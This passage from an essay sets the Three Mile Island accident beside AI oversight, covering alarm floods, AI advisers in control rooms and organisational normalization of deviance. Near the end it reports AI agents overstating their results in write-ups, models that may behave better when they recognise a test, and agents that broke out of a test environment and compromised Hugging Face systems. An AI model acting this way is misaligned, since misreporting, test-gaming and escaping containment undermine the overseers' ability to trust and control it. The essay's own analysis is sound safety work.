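These figures support treating screens and procedures as one design problem, but the sample is small and contains only events serious enough to report. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out many mismatches that operators noticed and corrected, and they do not claim to have estimated a causal effect for the whole industry. The data also cannot show whether digital control rooms are safer than the older ones they replaced, because that would require a comparison with older rooms and with the many hours in which nothing went wrong.

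### Alarm floods and AI advisers

Computers have also made it easier to add alarms, so alarm floods remain a problem. Under ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard, a flood begins when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The President's Commission counted more than 100 alarms in the early stages of the accident, which is too imprecise to give an exact rate. If 100 alarms came in the first ten minutes and the two control room operators shared them equally, each faced about five times the threshold. If the alarms were spread evenly over an hour, each operator was just below it. The threshold is useful for comparing plants, but a crew can miss an important alarm at either rate.

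Engineers can reduce a flood of alarms by removing needless ones or suppressing those that follow automatically from another fault. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, suggests that a large language model might filter alarms during a disturbance or help operators work out the state of the plant. Bye is chief scientist of the Halden human factors project in Norway, which studies how people and technology work together in nuclear plants. He presents the model as a possible addition to the operators' own analysis and is cautious about how far they could rely on it.

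One reason is accuracy. Bye writes that AI engineers may be pleased with correct answers 94 percent of the time, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. The comparison is a little unfair for an AI system that only advises operators, since the plant's safety need not depend on every piece of advice. Bye makes a similar point, arguing that designers could confine an AI system to a limited task and let conventional safety equipment protect the plant if it fails. This works well for a controller that keeps a tank at the right level. It is harder for an adviser, because a mistaken diagnosis can persuade operators to switch off the conventional equipment, as the Three Mile Island crew did after misdiagnosing the accident themselves.

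*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of how people use such advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The paper reports 47 participants, but its two groups, 23 without AI and 25 with it, add up to 48. Everyone had procedures on screen. The AI group also had a box that named the likely cause of a problem, sometimes before an alarm, and recommended what to do, including the exact setting for a control. Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, with an alarm flood in the last.

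The AI group reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the two groups were about equally successful in recovering the plant, and their mistakes had similar consequences. The AI group also had lower situational awareness (a poorer grasp of what was happening in the plant), although the paper's abstract lists better awareness among the system's benefits. During the alarm flood, the AI group found it difficult to recover the plant and to follow the recommended settings precisely.

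The group without AI scored higher on overall performance, but that result is hard to interpret because Abbas and colleagues define the measure in one place by recovery time, on which the AI group did better, and in another by how correctly participants stabilised the plant. The analysis was also exploratory, and averaging across scenarios may have hidden differences between an ordinary fault and a flood. Still, the AI group's faster recovery came with a loss of awareness, which is worrying because the crew at Unit 2 lacked understanding rather than speed.

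Abbas and colleagues summarise a nuclear experiment with better results, which tested a system that helped people identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. Among 32 graduate students, the system reduced errors and decision time by 25 percent each and raised decision accuracy by 18 percent. The students had trained for the task and passed a qualification test, but choosing a listed procedure is easier than recognising an accident that the procedures describe badly.

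Much of this research relies on students or other people with little experience of running a plant. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), another study in a simulated formaldehyde plant, had a larger sample of 92 participants, whom it describes as mostly junior engineers drawn from master's students, with an average age of 25. They worked in four groups with different combinations of improved alarms, on-screen procedures and AI support, which can help separate the effect of better alarms from that of AI. *NuHF Claw* (2026) reports a much smaller trial of an AI agent that monitors and supports operators during nuclear procedures. Three graduate students used it while shutting down a simulated reactor, with a reward for speed to add pressure. The trial can show that the software runs, but it is too small to show that it makes a crew safer.

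The NRC's 2020 guidelines on automation already cover aids for analysing a situation and making decisions, so its staff can apply them to an AI adviser. The NRC judged the evidence on some aspects of automation too limited to support detailed criteria, and left reviewers to consider those aspects case by case. Its March 2026 conference included a session on AI, *Me, Myself, and AI*, where its human factors specialists and speakers from industry and research discussed safety, trust and oversight.

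Bye, one of the speakers, argues that the requirements for testing a control-room system should stay the same whatever technology it uses. Under NUREG-0711, that would mean testing an AI adviser with real plant personnel, in realistic scenarios, as part of the complete control room. In some scenarios, the advice would have to be wrong and the ordinary instruments right, because a crew that performs well only with good advice has not shown that it can supervise the adviser.

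## How writers on AI use the accident

Some writers on AI cite Three Mile Island as a failure of displays, others as a failure of organisations or as a lesson about blame. Their retellings are short, and several get details of the plant wrong. Some of these errors don't affect the writer's argument, but others change which conclusions the accident can support.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions of control

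Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has developed one of the fullest accounts of automation that people can understand and correct. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he objects to an influential scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so each step towards automation takes some control away from people. Shneiderman measures automation and human control separately, so a design can score high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets its own focus and aperture, but the photographer chooses the picture and can touch the screen to move the focus. An airbag is highly automated and allows little human control because nobody has time to intervene. A piano has little automation and gives the player a lot of control.

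Shneiderman wants both measures to be high for complex tasks that designers do not fully understand. He writes that successful designs are "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable". In *Assured Autonomy and Control Centers* (2022), a chapter of his book *Human-Centered AI*, he applies this to large installations. He favours control centres where people supervise highly automated equipment and have a clear mental model of what it will do next, rather than systems that act without human intervention. NASA, utilities and air traffic controllers already work this way.

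*Book Review* (2022), from HFES, the professional society for human factors specialists, welcomed the book but said the field had been making many of the same points for 40 years. Unit 2 had a control centre too, with four licensed men in charge. They had a clear but wrong mental model of what would happen next, in which the system would go solid.

Shneiderman does not discuss Three Mile Island in the 2020 paper. His examples of excessive automation are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Patriot missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, and a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Applying his ideas to the PORV lamp is therefore an inference, but an easy one, because his design principles are specific enough to check the lamp against.

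One principle is to continuously display the objects that matter. The lamp continuously displayed the electric power to the valve rather than the valve's position. *An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (2020), which uses a form of logic programming to explain the accident, gets this detail right. According to its summary, the operator also did not notice the alarm for high water in the sump. But Frederick knew about the water within half an hour, so a missed alarm cannot explain why nobody traced it to the reactor.

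Shneiderman also asks for informative feedback that acknowledges each action, and for completion reports that confirm the job is done. The lamp showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, but the crew took it to mean that the valve had closed. Both kinds of message are useful to operators, but designers have to make them look different.

These principles would have helped less with the pressurizer gauge, which continuously and accurately displayed the level in the pressurizer. The crew mistakenly treated that level as a measure of the water over the core. A designer who followed the principles would still have needed to know that the water might boil, and that the core therefore needed its own display.

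### When people have too much control

Shneiderman warns about excessive automation and also about "excessive human control", meaning designs that let people make deadly mistakes an interlock or guard could have prevented. Pilots can engage reverse thrust only after a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Hospital patients can give themselves pain relief by pressing a trigger, but the pump then blocks another dose for six to ten minutes.

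This warning fits Unit 2 better than the one about excessive automation. The injection pumps started correctly, and an operator could cut them back within minutes on his own judgement.

Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, offers another way to divide the work, by "time frames of control". In aviation, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane minute by minute, ground controllers and airline managers make decisions by the hour, and managers plan maintenance by the week. The NRC's rule after the accident divided control in a similar way. In most cases, the equipment kept injection running for at least 20 minutes before operators could decide whether to stop it.

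In the same essay, Shneiderman says that people should be able to override the machine, but admits this can conflict with preventing unsafe actions. A car that could not exceed the speed limit by more than 20 miles per hour would save many lives, he writes, but it would also slow a parent taking an injured child to hospital. High pressure injection presents the same difficulty, because cold water at high pressure can endanger the reactor vessel, so operators must be able to stop it. Any interlock that kept injection running would therefore need an exception, and someone would have to judge correctly when the exception applied.

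*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes a system that handles this conflict well. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters takes control from the pilot when the plane is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014. It acts only after the point at which a pilot would normally have pulled up, so it seldom interferes with flying. This matters because people switch off systems that intervene needlessly.

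Injection at Unit 2 lacked that restraint. It had sometimes started after ordinary turbine shutdowns, and operators had become used to bypassing it. An interlock that prevented them from bypassing it would have caused constant trouble until engineers reduced the unnecessary starts. The F-16 system also has a narrow task and uses no machine learning, so its success is weak evidence about when an AI system with a broad task should overrule a person.

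### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how operators are blamed after accidents. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology, despite having limited control over it. Elish had self-driving cars in mind. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car, faced possible criminal charges.

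Her main evidence on Three Mile Island is press coverage. On 11 April 1979 the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story that summer began with the operators, whose failure to understand the reactor's condition had made a small accident much worse, and left the poor design of control rooms until the end. *Time* also ran a headline blaming human error.

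These few headlines show that prominent outlets concentrated on the crew, but not how typical such coverage was. The official inquiries are weaker evidence for Elish's argument, since most of them spread the blame widely. She presents the President's Commission's phrase "except for human failures" as contrasting faulty people with sound technology, but the commissioners did not mean only the crew.

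Elish gets two technical details wrong. She writes that the closed emergency feedwater valves had no indicator in the control room, but the President's Commission reported that each valve had a light and that a maintenance tag hid only one of them. She also says that the automatic system had a direct reading of the water in the steam generator and the operators did not. The important missing gauge was for the water over the reactor core, and the automatic system lacked that reading too. It shut down the reactor because pressure was high, and later started injecting water because pressure was low.

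Both errors make the crew look more helpless than they were. The first does little to weaken Elish's argument, because the eight-minute delay in opening the valves did not significantly affect the outcome. The second matters more, because it suggests that the automatic system had vital information that the crew lacked. In fact the crew could see the pressure too, and the system did better partly because it did not use the pressurizer level.

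The crew had enough control to defeat the emergency cooling, so their control was not limited in the ordinary sense. Elish quotes the journalist Mike Gray, who said in a 1999 documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. She treats this as an example of blame, but his claim about the cause agrees with the commission's. Her argument still holds if it rests on the crew's limited knowledge, which she also mentions. Operators can cause the damage directly and still receive an unfair share of the blame, because other people wrote their procedures and chose their instruments.

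The same reasoning applies to someone who has a stop button for an AI system but no good way to tell when to press it. That person has formal control and will probably get the blame for pressing the button wrongly or too late.

### Buttons and explanations

*Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) cites the accident in arguing against hiding the controls of automated systems in touchscreens and menus. It proposes physical controls that move to match the state of the system. For example, a wall switch would flip by itself when home automation turned off the light. Some controls would resist an unsafe action, perhaps yielding to extra force, and others would rise from the panel to suggest the next step. The team has made early prototypes but has not yet shown that the prototypes help people supervise automation.

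Goedicke and colleagues write that automation at the plant followed "a design philosophy that sidelined human control". Their criticism of the alarms and the slow printer is sound, but the crew could easily override the emergency pumps, which does not fit this claim. Unit 2's control room was also full of physical switches and lamps, so it is poor evidence that physical controls are better than screens. The same paper gives a stronger example, the collision of the USS John S. McCain, a warship whose steering and throttle controls were buried in touchscreen menus.

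The proposal could still have helped at Unit 2, depending on what moved the controls. A self-moving switch connected to a sensor on the PORV would have stayed at "open" and exposed the leak. But if the switch had been connected to the circuit that worked the lamp, it would have moved to "closed" after 13 seconds and probably looked more convincing than the lamp did.

A control that resisted throttling the pumps when the water was near boiling would have made the crew's most damaging decision harder to carry out. But its designers would have had to choose that condition before the accident, when training and procedures treated a full pressurizer as the danger. If they had followed those procedures, the control might have resisted leaving the pumps on.

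Hobbs and Li use the accident to argue for transparency and describe the plant as "one of the most complex computer controlled systems of its time". The President's Commission, however, found little sign of modern information technology in the control room. The room had a computer, but the automatic equipment that mattered most that morning responded to simple conditions such as low pressure.

Hobbs and Li conclude that people working with automation need clear information and good training. This conclusion does not depend on the computer, since a lamp on a simple circuit can mislead as badly as a screen. They also fault the system for not explaining what it was doing, but that was a smaller problem at Unit 2. The crew knew that injection had started. Had the panel correctly shown that low pressure triggered it, they might still have cut the flow, because they had already seen the low pressure.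 They needed to know that the reactor was leaking and its water was close to boiling.

Explanations of AI systems can have the same gap. An agent might faithfully explain why it took an action while both it and its supervisor were wrong about the situation. The supervisor then needs evidence about the situation from another source.

### Warnings that became routine

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) treat better displays as a minor part of the remedy in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC is a score for how well a model performs on a test. They group Three Mile Island with Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argue that people knew about the hazards behind such disasters but organisations failed to act. In their view, AI developers concentrate on the properties of a model, such as its benchmark scores, when safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and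 equipment around it.

The record supports both points. Babcock & Wilcox did not act on Dunn's warning, and the lamp is a small example of a component that met its specification but still contributed to an accident.

Kroll and colleagues are also wary of methods that leave operators and users to notice risk, such as monitoring after deployment and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Their position conflicts with that of Goedicke and colleagues, who want to give operators better means to intervene. Either approach might have worked at Unit 2, since an indicator of the valve's actual position would have helped the operators, and Dunn's rule would have protected the core without one. The rule was much cheaper, but it required a company to act on a warning.

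*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed organisational comparison. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger launch to describe how people gradually come to accept a warning sign or a broken rule as routine because nothing terrible has followed. The paper names four causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, weakening independent oversight, and "structural secrecy", in which the division of labour keeps information from people who need it. Three Mile Island is its main example of structural secrecy.

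Barkett and colleagues write that the reactor "had accumulated years of minor anomalies" which staff handled through improvised workarounds. But Elish dates the start of Unit 2's commercial operation to December 1978, only three months before the accident. Workers can still get used to a warning in less time than that. After weeks of high temperature readings from the drain pipe below the PORV, the crew no longer took them as a sign of an open valve. This is a better example than the one Barkett and colleagues give, and it suits their comparison with AI companies, which they describe as young institutions without mature safety standards.

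The idea is a weaker fit for the decision to cut injection. Barkett and colleagues emphasise a gap between formal procedures and actual practice, but here the accepted rule was itself dangerous, because the crew's training and written procedures encouraged them to throttle the pumps. This supports a different claim in the paper, that an organisation can comply with every safety process and still fail.

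Barkett and colleagues also write that safety information never reached people with the authority and knowledge to act on it. It did not reach the operators, but Kelly's memo about Davis-Besse did reach the department at Babcock & Wilcox that handled training and procedures, where, by Devanney's account, someone dismissed it. Barkett and colleagues do not mention Davis-Besse in their account of the accident, although one of their recommendations would have addressed that case. They recommend that organisations answer every safety objection in writing and have a route for escalating it outside the management chain that is under pressure to produce.

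Barkett and colleagues find all four causes in AI development. Companies compete to release models, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, separate safety researchers from those who decide on deployment, and largely evaluate themselves. They concede that this evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it, and that the same policy changes might come from organisations learning as they go. To distinguish the two, they propose checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety information, which would suggest learning, or after competitors' moves, which would suggest eroding standards. The three disasters cannot settle the question, because a study of organisations that failed does not show how many others drifted in the same way without an accident.

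### Where the comparison with AI holds and breaks

Barkett and colleagues compare people who test AI models with the reactor operators, who could not form an accurate picture of the reactor. Testers cannot verify that whatever makes a model behave safely in a test will also do so in use. Most of the comparisons that follow are inferences, not claims made in these papers.

The closest parallel to the PORV lamp is an AI agent's report of its own work. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, but their write-ups overstated the results. Anyone relying on the write-ups alone would have been like an operator relying on the lamp. As with the lamp, the remedy is to measure the result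 separately.

However, the lamp was easier to interpret than an AI agent's reports. Anyone who knew the wiring knew that the lamp would mislead exactly when the valve failed to respond to a change in power. An agent's reports have no such rule, so a supervisor may know that some are wrong without knowing which ones.

A larger difference is that an AI model might recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, while a valve behaves the same whether or not engineers are testing it. If so, a good test result would reveal less about the model than about a valve. Barkett and colleagues point to a simpler problem, that AI systems have done well on evaluations while behaving in worrying ways the tests were not designed to detect.

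Reactor operators know when they are in a simulator, but nuclear regulators still find simulator tests useful. If a control room had an AI adviser, reviewers would have to allow for the possibility that the AI, like the crew, could tell it was being tested.

The nuclear industry also had an independent physical check. The boiling point of water at a given pressure is known, so the NRC could require a 50°F margin below it, and losing that margin would reveal trouble whatever the pressurizer gauge showed. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their comparison, because engineers can inspect a shuttle's seals and measure the erosion, while the important properties of an AI system are harder to measure. Supervisors have no comparable way to measure whether an agent is still doing the task they gave it.

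The automatic system at Unit 2 was right to start the injection pumps, but an AI agent may be wrong. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Leaving those agents alone would have been the wrong response. The NRC could tell operators to leave injection running because engineers understood what the pumps did and could state when stopping them was safe. Such a rule is much harder to write for an agent that can choose its own methods.
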